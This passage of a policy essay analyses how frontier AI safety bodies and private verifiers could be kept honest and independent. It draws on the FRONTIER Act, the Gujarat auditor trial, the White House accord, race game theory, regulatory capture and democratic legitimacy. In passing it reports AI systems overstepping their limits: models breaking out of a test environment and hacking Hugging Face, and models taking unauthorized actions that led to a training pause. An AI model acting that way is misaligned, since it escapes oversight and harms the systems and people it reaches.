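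Two other parts of the bill offer better protection than the office does. The developer would have to publish the verifier's report, so the White House could not stop publication just by giving the Commerce Department an order, as it did with CAISI. State attorneys general could also request the reports and sue developers for up to $1 million a day per violation. But the federal attorney general could put a state's lawsuit on hold by filing another over the same violations, which limits the states' independence.

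States have begun to require or encourage private checks. Wilf-Townsend reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. A new Connecticut law creates a pilot programme in which state-approved verifiers assess AI systems. California passed laws in October on how to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

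The FRONTIER Act would stop states from requiring developers to undergo audits, disclose catastrophic risks or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names Illinois's law as one of the bill's targets. A single national rule would save developers from repeating similar audits for different states. But without Illinois's law, a weak under secretary could lower standards throughout the country. Congress was still considering the bill in late October.

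### What happened when factories could not choose their auditors

Both the bill and Illinois's law depend on private checkers telling the truth about large companies. The best evidence on how to achieve this comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have private auditors measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test another system, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

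Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid pollution), but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. Factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely factories usually differ). Most of the reduction came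 from the worst polluters.

The trial is strong evidence against letting developers choose their verifiers. The FRONTIER Act forbids payments that depend on the result when a developer hires someone to audit whether it follows its own safety plan, but the developer can still reward a friendly auditor by hiring them again.

Suppose a critical report makes a developer 30 percentage points less likely to renew a verifier's contract, while a falsely favourable report carries some risk that the government will discover it and revoke the verifier's licence. If the verifier has one client, lying pays whenever that risk is below 30 percent. If it has four equally valuable clients, losing its licence would end all four contracts, so lying pays only when the risk is below 7.5 percent. If verifiers are assigned at random and paid a fixed fee, a critical report doesn't reduce the verifier's income, so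 even a small risk of discovery makes honesty the better choice.

The researchers changed how they selected, paid and checked auditors at the same time, so the trial does not show how much random assignment would achieve by itself. Random assignment might achieve little for AI, because there are few qualified verifiers and even fewer very large developers. If three verifiers share five companies, each will soon meet the same companies again.

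Checking an AI verifier is also harder than checking a pollution reading, because nobody can directly measure whether a company's precautions against catastrophe are adequate. Some tests can be repeated, however. A second tester can check again whether a model helps novices with a cyberattack, just as a second engineer can measure the same chimney again. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary order a repeat assessment at any time. Using a different verifier for unannounced repeats would bring the American system closer to Gujarat's, at least for reproducible results.

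### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. Each agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring worked. An outside auditor would check it too. A committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure that any problems were fixed (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

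The president called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The accord sets no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Companies can therefore choose their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did, and no regulator can revoke a bad auditor's licence.

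The "independent committee" is also not fully independent of the company. Directors who are not managers can challenge a chief executive, and may worry about lawsuits or the company's reputation. But they still owe their main duty to the company, which may gain from releasing a model before the auditors are satisfied. The president separately suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Such a committee could be independent of the companies, but not of the president if he chose its members.

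At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor had examined any models.

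Publicity may still give the accord some effect, because the companies have made specific promises with the president, and journalists and investors can see who fails to hire an auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to outside evaluation, but the accord brings in companies that might not have acted alone. It also leaves open turning its steps into law later. However, Crowell & Moring says that regular meetings to agree on standards could expose the companies to antitrust suits. Some plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

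Politicians can influence private auditors even without a licensing system. Administration officials were sceptical of many of the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. Eastland reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". A company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House might choose a less critical auditor without anyone telling it to.

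### Industry pressure in place of political pressure

Critics of private regulation argue that it trades political pressure for industry pressure. The president can dismiss the head of a public testing unit, while a developer can help elect an SRO's board or decline to rehire a private verifier. In finance, for example, companies that issued bonds paid private agencies to rate them, and reliance on those ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

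One remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal office, funded by industry fees, that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to developers. Assignment by lottery would also offer some protection from politicians, because an official could not send the harshest auditor to a company that had annoyed the president. But the president could dismiss the head of the office, and might use that power to pressure the office into accrediting only lenient auditors. The fee system would also be voluntary, and the developers with the most to hide would have the most reason to stay out.

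The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes keeping industry money out of decisions about what counts as "safe" and "tested", while still letting companies pay for shared testing equipment. This would address the problem of weak standards, which random assignment cannot solve, since an honest auditor who applies a weak standard will approve a dangerous model. It would also help with what the article calls "composition drift", in which supposedly public board members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. However, funding for the standards work would have to come from the government or from donors, who have their own views about AI.

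| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who can punish bad checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's trial system | A random draw | A common pool | The regulator and researchers |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Presumably the developer | The under secretary |
| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Nobody under the accord |
| Clearinghouse of the Federation of American Scientists | The clearinghouse | Industry fees | The clearinghouse |
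| Thomas's SRO | The SRO uses its own staff | A charge on computing | The board and the supervisor |

Congress could correct the FRONTIER Act's main weakness, shown in the table, without creating a new regulator. The under secretary could assign licensed verifiers by public lottery, after excluding those with a conflict of interest, and pay them from a compulsory fee. Developers would probably object that a new verifier would need months to understand their systems. Assignments lasting two or three years would make this happen less often, but the developer should have no say in the next assignment.

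Public supervision is the last remedy, and it works only when politicians and developers want different things. Suppose an SRO's board would be too lenient in 40 percent of its decisions, and the supervisor would be too lenient in 50 percent. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be too lenient in 20 percent of decisions, so the supervisor would catch half of the board's errors. But the same companies can lobby both. If the supervisor were too lenient every time the board was, it would catch none of the board's errors.

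Private bodies protect best against a president who wants to punish a particular developer, because the president cannot easily order an outside verifier to invent a danger. They protect much less against a president who agrees with developers that safety checks should be light. Even then, a verifier's published report could inform state attorneys general, customers and voters, but only if someone had kept the verifier honest.

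## Whose interests should the body serve when developers' own are unclear?

A safety body that can resist pressure from ministers and developers still has to decide whose interests to serve. In older regulated industries this is fairly easy, because a company's long-term interest is clear and mostly matches the public's. AI developers' interests are less clear, because the companies have asked for very different rules in different years and their staff disagree about what the companies should want.

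### What a telephone company wants

Suppose a company spends $1 billion laying telephone cables. It needs $150 million a year from customers, of which $50 million runs the network and $100 million repays investors. Once the cables are in the ground, nobody can use them for anything else. A minister who wants cheap calls before an election can then cut the company's income to $60 million, and the company will keep operating because it still covers its running costs. Investors who foresee this will not pay for the cables, so the country ends up with poor telephone service.

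An independent regulator that sets a fair price lets investors get their money back and gives customers a network without their paying monopoly prices. This is another commitment problem, but here the company is the one that fears a broken promise.

Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Britain, Chile, Jamaica and the Philippines in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994). They concluded that different systems could attract investment if they met three conditions. The rules had to limit the regulator's discretion, the system had to be hard for the government to change, and somebody, usually the courts, had to enforce both limits. An independent regulator was therefore only one possible solution. A country with reliable courts but weak public agencies might do better to write the company's terms into an enforceable licence.

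A regulator in this position can take the company's stated wishes fairly seriously, because a company whose cables will last for decades has good reason to want the decades of stable rules it asks for.

### Why AI developers are harder to read

AI developers also spend heavily on equipment, so they have some of the same fears. But AI chips go out of date within years, and a data centre can serve customers in many countries. Rules that stayed the same for 20 years would not help a developer much, because nobody knows what it will be selling by then.

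Developers' views also change as the technology does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, says he thinks early proposals for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about their dangers, but he now wants the industry to slow down. He may have been right both times. But a body that had decided in 2023 that avoiding a pause was in the industry's long-term interest would still be working against the slowdown he now wants.

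Many developers also hope that the winner will take most of the market. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company that expects to win much of that may dislike any rule that holds back the leader, while one that expects to lose may welcome it, though both may be wrong about their chances.

Finally, an AI company may not have a single view. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading developers signed a letter, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have gone further and backed the pause in the Sanders bill, according to Scripps News'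 *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Anthropic also has shareholders now, and it warned them in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out.

### What developers have asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke those licences. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. By then OpenAI had asked the Trump administration to exempt developers from state rules on advanced models in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic disagreed, and its head, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed an attempt in Congress to block state AI laws without replacing them with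 federal ones.

The AI industry has funded both positions. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI rules. Brockman gave his own money, so the fund is poor evidence of OpenAI's official view. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that favours safeguards. But according to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, Anthropic's donations cannot be used to influence elections, so candidates who favour safety rules may have less support than people assumed.

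By June 2026, developers wanted federal frameworks. Google proposed its industry-run body, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to a wise tree that takes a day to say hello. According to an account from Fudan University, Anthropic also raised the idea of a pause that month, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped together and could check on one another.

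In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 12 September Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed with him. Later that month, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again.

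Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require testing, place evaluators inside companies and limit the use of new models to build their successors. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

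The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The group estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants from every developer, would delay it by about two months.

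Developers' requests also depend on what governments want to hear. Senators were interested in licensing in 2023, and the new administration wanted light rules in 2025. The president plainly disliked the calls of September 2026, so they are better evidence of what developers believe.

### Four explanations

There are four common explanations for why developers ask for regulation. Each one predicts different conduct.

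| Explanation | The developer would | The developer would not |
|---|---|---|
| It sincerely fears harm | Accept real costs before any law requires them | Release a model whose safety testers could not judge |
| It wants to escape a race | Ask for rules that bind everyone, and do little alone | Oppose binding rules |
| It wants to raise rivals' costs | Favour licences and limits on freely shared models | Support rules that hurt the market leader most |
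| It wants protection from courts and officials | Ask for legal shields and fixed procedures | Accept lawsuits as well as regulation |

There is some evidence that developers are sincere, but it is uneven. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a large part of its lead. Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work after its models took unauthorized actions. OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that testers later told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

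Anthropic's training delay is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would not have made it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so it is unclear how much the announcement contributed, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

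The developers' wish to escape a race explains more of their record. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without such safeguards. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise on capability thresholds, and its June pause proposal applied only if its rivals stopped too. The employees' letter describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. This explanation fits 2025 less well, because a company that wanted to escape a race should have welcomed the binding rules that Altman opposed that year. He might reply that American rules would not have bound Chinese companies.

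Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told the Security Council that the race is "the product of choices". Companies can exaggerate their helplessness. Anthropic, as the leader, could have slowed down more than it did without falling far behind, but METR found that its progress had roughly doubled in speed.

Developers that wanted to raise their rivals' costs might ask the government to require licences, as OpenAI did in 2023, or to limit open models, which anyone can download and change. In July 2026 nearly every large technology company signed a letter urging the government to protect open models, but The AI Daily Brief (2026) notes that Anthropic did not. A company threatened by free competitors would not sign, but neither would one worried about safety, because, as Ball points out, people who can download a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

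A general slowdown would suit whoever is ahead. Amodei argues that a coordinated one would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But Musk, whose company was behind, also supported the idea, which is odd if its main purpose was to keep Anthropic ahead. OpenAI also gave up on licensing in 2025, just as cheaper rivals were appearing and a barrier would have helped it most.

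The two parts of the last explanation fit different companies. OpenAI's request for exemption from state rules fits a wish for legal protection. Amodei, by contrast, wants states to be free to pass stricter laws. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. But Anthropic's call for a fair legal process after the ban on Fable 5 fits a wish for protection from officials.

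No single explanation fits both companies, or even OpenAI in both 2023 and 2025. The race probably explains most of what developers did in 2026. But a sincere company in a race would also do little on its own and ask for rules that bind everyone, so we cannot distinguish the first two explanations by developers' conduct so far.

### Two firms in a race

An example with invented payoffs shows why a developer might want a rule that it would not follow alone. Two firms, A and B, each choose to hold back for safety or race. Each pair of numbers lists A's payoff first, then B's.

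| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Firms A and B each earn 2 more by racing than by holding back, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and earn 3 each, although each would earn 6 if both held back. Now suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 3 on any firm that races. A firm that races alone then earns 5 instead of 8, and if both race, neither earns anything, so both hold back. Each now earns 6 instead of 3, so both should want the regulator to succeed.

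Suppose instead that A expects to win most of the market, and so values a race between the two firms at 7.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A races | 8, 1 | 7, 3 |

A now prefers a race to joint restraint. The same fine still makes both firms hold back, because B holds back regardless of what A does, and A earns 6 by holding back and 5 by racing. But the regulator has made A worse off by 1 instead of better off by 3, so A has a reason to hide its training runs, lobby for exemptions or get the regulator's head replaced. In the first case the regulator mostly checks a promise that both firms want kept, but here it has to enforce a rule against a firm that wants enforcement to fail.

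If B is equally confident, the fine of 3 may not be enough. Each firm holds back if it expects the other to do so, but if each expects the other to race, racing earns 4 even after the fine, while holding back earns 1. Only a fine above 6 rules out a race. If the regulator catches one case of racing in four, the fine must be above 24, compared with 8 when neither firm expected to win.

Researchers' models differ on which situation is more realistic. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), each company earns 2 per round if both develop unsafely and 1 if both are careful, so racing is always more profitable in the short run. The danger comes only at the end, when the winner of a prize of 100 may suffer a setback, which every unsafe round makes more likely. A regulator in that world would have to make companies bear some of the final loss earlier. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe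 Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played rival companies for at least five rounds, and players who were behind turned to unsafe development. A body that watches only the leading developer could therefore miss the most reckless one.

The value of winning the race may matter most. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, and gives the winner of a safe race a payoff of 1 and the loser 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing safely is almost as good as winning when W is small. The loser gets nothing if W is 1, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains that this leaves much less room for an agreement to pause. If companies reason in the same way, those that expect the winner to take everything will be the hardest to restrain.

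*To regulate or not* (2019) found that regulating a race helps only under certain conditions, because individual and common interests do not always conflict, and in some long races society gains from more risk-taking.

The payoffs above also leave out the public. Two firms that agree to hold back may earn 6 each because their models are safer, or because customers pay more when new products arrive slowly. Amodei's plan for coordination among developers would need government support because some of it might otherwise break competition law. Before granting an exemption, a government would have to ask whether the firms gained from safer models or from higher prices.

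### How an industry can benefit from its own regulator

President Trump responded to Amodei on 14 September 2026 by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Bessent, who warned of regulatory capture that month, feared that the companies would profit from strong rules. Yeni Şafak reports that he thought capture by the large developers would "stop innovation" and wanted more open models instead. Regulation could ruin the companies or benefit them, depending on the rules.

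The economist George Stigler gave a general answer to the president's question in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. His examples included the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. More recently, Philip Morris, the leading American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that put cigarettes under federal regulation, while its main rivals opposed it. Limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to catch up.

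Stigler's argument depends on who has a reason to pay attention. Suppose a rule would cost five developers $400 million each, or $2 billion in total, and bring 330 million people benefits worth $10 each, or $3.3 billion in total. The rule is worth having, but each developer has enough at stake to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone would write to a legislator over $10.

In 1991, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed another route to capture, in which an industry gains from a regulator that keeps quiet about what it knows. This is a particular danger for a body that tests AI models. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people allege capture too easily. They wanted evidence that the industry had deliberately moved policy away from the public interest, and by that standard a developer's support for a law does little to prove capture. They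 also pointed out that capture can weaken rules as well as create barriers to competitors.

AI has several features that make capture more likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the philosopher Thomas Metcalf, who lists rapid innovation, companies' superior knowledge and the concentration of resources in a few hands.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study of AI policy, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande asked 17 experts what capture would look like in the United States and how companies might achieve it. The experts worried mainly that it would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems politicians discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine control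 of information.

The interviews record the informed opinions of a small group, given before the developers' requests of 2025 and 2026. They show which channels experts suspected but do not measure how much any law changed. They also suggest that Bessent's worry about a barrier to competitors is only part of the problem, since a developer could also capture a safety body by making it lenient.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Their accounts of what AI would do supported some kinds of regulation and made others seem unreasonable. This fits the experts' concern about agenda-setting, though senators may have reached similar views without the industry's influence.

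Evidence from other fields is more systematic. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 federal rules and nearly 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies changed their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but other commenters had no such influence. This may be because the business comments contained better information. A safety body that consulted the public on its AI tests could expect the same pattern, because developers know the most and can afford to write the longest replies.

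### Three possible mandates

A legislature could tell a safety body to serve the public alone, to balance safety with the growth of the industry, or to serve developers' "true" long-term interests. Suppose a model would benefit its users by 30 and earn its developer a profit of 20, but cause expected harm of 40 to other people.

| Mandate | What the body calculates | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the public alone | 30 − 40 = −10 | Block |
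| Balance safety with growth | 30 + 20 − 40 = 10 | Release, unless profit counts for less than half |
| Serve the developer's "true" interests | 20 minus the developer's later losses | Depends on the body's guess |

A body that serves only the public does not have to be hostile to AI, because it counts the users' benefit of 30 in full and would approve the model if the harm fell to 25. Profit is harder to handle, because some of it reaches the public as wages, taxes and pensions. The law should say whether the body may count that share, since a body that counted the whole profit would in effect be applying the second mandate.

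The view that the body should serve the public also has broad support. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

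The balancing mandate gives the body two missions, as the Atomic Energy Commission had, so the law should at least rank them. Since 2023, for example, Britain's financial regulators have had to support growth and competitiveness, but only as far as their main objectives allow. If an AI body had a similar duty, it could choose whichever of two equally safe requirements costs developers less, but it could not approve the model in the table for the sake of the profit.

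The third mandate has some appeal. In the second race, A and B may both expect to win most of the market, and at least one of them must be wrong. If racing would really earn each firm 3, a body that made them hold back would benefit both, much as a telephone regulator helps investors by keeping prices steady. A disaster caused by one developer could also turn the public against all of them.

But nobody can check what a company's true interest is. In the table, the body would block the model if it expected an accident or a public backlash to cause later losses above 20, and release it if it expected smaller losses. A director who disliked AI could choose an estimate of 30, and one who wanted a job in the industry could choose 5. If the developer objected, the body could reply that the developer did not understand its own interests. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 of much the same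 danger in politics, where rulers who claim to know what people "really" want can ignore what they say.

The body would also have to decide who speaks for the company. At Anthropic, it could choose the chief executive, who wants to slow down, the shareholders, whom the prospectus warns about a slowdown, or the employees who signed the July letter. Each choice leads to a different policy, so a trustee with this mandate would in effect write the mandate itself. The public mandate also requires judgment, but legislators can at least name the dangers and set the acceptable level of risk.

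A body that serves the public gets nearly all the benefits of the third mandate. Preventing a disaster also protects the industry, and the body can prevent one without knowing what Anthropic or OpenAI truly wants.

### What compelled disclosure can settle

Even a body that serves only the public needs to know whether developers are doing what they promise. Much of this is factual, and a legal duty to disclose could settle it. Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its training delay took place, since no outsider saw the original date or will see training start. A body with the power to demand the schedule and computing records could check. It could also find out how much computing power a developer devotes to safety, how many incidents the developer has had, and whether it applied its own safety rules before a release.

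Such records would also help distinguish between some of the four explanations. A company's internal forecasts might show that it expected a proposed licence to cost its rivals much more than itself. Board papers might show that it would accept a slower pace if everyone else did, as in the first race, or that it expected to win and preferred to continue. But directors would write their papers more carefully once they knew a regulator would read them.

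Voluntary openness is less reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but Mowshowitz reports that they have given less, partly to protect valuable secrets. He also complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping its own separate one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that developers need "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down.

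Some questions need judgment even with full access. Anthropic exempts safety research from its 14-day wait and decides which research qualifies. A project that teaches a model to follow instructions more exactly could make it both safer and more useful to customers. An inspector can find out what the researchers did, but classifying the work would require a rule in the law or a decision by the body.

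Disclosure also cannot prove that a company is sincere or show how it will behave once its circumstances change, but the body rarely needs to know either. Tech Trenches scorns Anthropic's motives but accepts that the company did postpone something, because the prospectus mentioned a delay and a false statement there carries legal risk. If lying to a safety body carried a similar penalty, the body could rely on a developer's records without trusting the developer.

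## Is it legitimate to resist current voters, and who corrects the body?

A safety body that serves the public may have to refuse something the public wants. Suppose a new model could shorten hospital waiting lists, and most voters want it released immediately. The body blocks the model because it could also help someone make a biological weapon. The body may be right about the danger, but nobody elected it, and voters could reasonably ask why its judgment should prevail over theirs.

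### The case against rule by experts

Plato thought that experts devoted to the common good should rule, and called them guardians. Dahl's *On Democracy* (1998) treats this idea as democracy's main rival. Supporters of rule by experts have to show that experts know better than other people what a government should do, and that people can safely trust them with power.

Dahl, a political scientist, doubted that experts know enough to decide for the public or can be trusted with the power to do so. A doctor may know best how to treat an illness, but the patient decides whether to have the treatment. Governments also have to choose between good things, such as preserving a wilderness and keeping miners in work, and scientific training does not settle such choices. Biologists can estimate how much an AI model would help someone make a weapon, but they cannot work out from biology how long sick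 people should wait for a useful medical tool to reduce that danger. Even wise rulers tend to abuse their power eventually, and nobody has found a good way to choose or remove them.

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture in Chile, Dahl (1985) tested the argument on nuclear weapons, where he thought the case for guardians was about as strong as it could be. Few decisions are as technical or could kill as many people. Yet the experts had made mistakes that common sense might have prevented. American planners put several warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union did the same, and arms control became harder. In 1982 the command centre that would warn of an attack still had no reliable emergency power supply. Secrecy hid such mistakes from the public.

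Dahl also cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people imagined a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain option when the researchers described the results as lives saved, but most chose the gamble when the researchers described the same results as deaths. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. Expertise may improve people's estimates of risk, but it gives them no special skill at deciding how much risk to accept.

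These examples support the conclusion that experts should not have the final say, but they do not show that politicians would have made fewer mistakes. Dahl accepted that democracies must delegate authority, but he distinguished this from giving it up so completely that the people can recover it only by revolution. A safety body that the legislature can overrule or abolish is therefore not a guardian in his sense. It becomes more like one if it chooses the acceptable level of risk itself or is nearly impossible to abolish.

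Lafont (2020) argues in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* that being able to take power back is not enough for democracy. Citizens who let a dictator decide everything would not live in a democracy, even if they could later change their minds. She objects to "blind deference", which means obeying someone whose decisions you have no reason to expect to match your own informed view. A voter who cannot follow a biological test can still avoid blind deference, but she needs reason to think that the testers weigh danger and delay roughly as she would, not just that they are clever.

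Lafont would say that voters need to know the testers' reasons, even if the testers are probably right. Testers who approve a model may think it is harmless, or they may think its benefits are worth some deaths. A voter who accepts the second reason would have to accept similar trade-offs elsewhere. The state also forces people to obey its decisions, so it owes them reasons that take their own views seriously.

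Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that people have many reasonable ways to rely on others without deferring blindly. One might be to look at past results. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people don't need to understand the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. A new AI safety body will have hardly any record, so it has to rely more on explaining itself.

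Lafont's objection is very strong against a body with a vague instruction to "make AI safe", because voters cannot predict what values it will apply. The objection is much weaker if legislators have debated and set an acceptable level of risk, and the body only judges whether a model stays within it.

### Why voters might accept limits

*Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit 2004) argues that taking some decisions away from politicians can make a country more democratic. Politicians have a stake in where the boundaries of their own electoral districts fall, so many countries have a commission draw them instead. Parliament keeps what Pettit calls hands-off control, since it can change the commission's rules but does not draw the map.

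Public anger can distort decisions too. Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, lost ground in the 1988 US presidential election after his opponent publicized a terrible crime by a prisoner on temporary release from a state prison. Yet Massachusetts's crime figures compared well with other states'. Pettit would let a commission compare the overall harms and benefits of sentencing policies. After an AI-assisted attack, a safety body could similarly ask whether banning a whole class of models would prevent more harm than it caused.

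According to Pettit, democratic governments can overlook a policy that people's shared values support, or adopt one that serves only a faction. Elections help with overlooked policies, because rival parties search for ideas that voters will like. To stop factional policies, citizens need to be able to challenge decisions before courts and other independent bodies. He compares these bodies to newspaper editors, who do not write the articles but can send them back, so writers take more care.

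This defence depends on Pettit's view that democracy should act on people's shared reasons rather than the will of the majority. Someone who thinks the majority should get its way will not accept it. Shared reasons are also not enough to decide the matter when people disagree about how much medical progress to give up for protection from attacks. Pettit suggests that people may then still agree on a procedure, such as a majority vote among representatives, referral to an impartial committee or even a lottery. His argument therefore does not settle whether legislators or the safety body should choose the level of risk.

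Another reply is that voters may bind themselves. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Voters who expect to be tempted by a popular but dangerous product could likewise create a body that will refuse to approve it. But Jon Elster, the social theorist who made this comparison famous in 1979, later doubted it because constitution-makers often bind other people instead of themselves.

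How much this matters depends on how long the commitment lasts. If new voters replace the 2 percent of the electorate who die each year, about 13 percent of voters will be new after seven years and 25 percent after fourteen. Many of the others will have changed their minds. The self-binding argument therefore supports a seven-year mandate better than a fourteen-year one, and hardly supports a permanent one.

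### Protecting future voters' choices

Some of the people a safety body protects are too young to vote or have not been born, so they cannot bind themselves or anyone else. Dahl's own argument suggests that they need help, because he observed that governments neglect adults who have no vote. He quoted John Stuart Mill's complaint in 1861 that Parliament never looked at a question through a working man's eyes. British workers eventually won the vote, but that remedy is not available to people who have not been born.

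In *Representing future generations*, Thompson (2010) proposes democratic trusteeship, in which the present generation acts as a trustee of the democratic process so that future citizens can make informed decisions together and control their own governments. In the weaker version, the present generation must leave future citizens at least as much capacity to govern themselves as it has. In the stronger version, it should give them as much control as possible without reducing its own.

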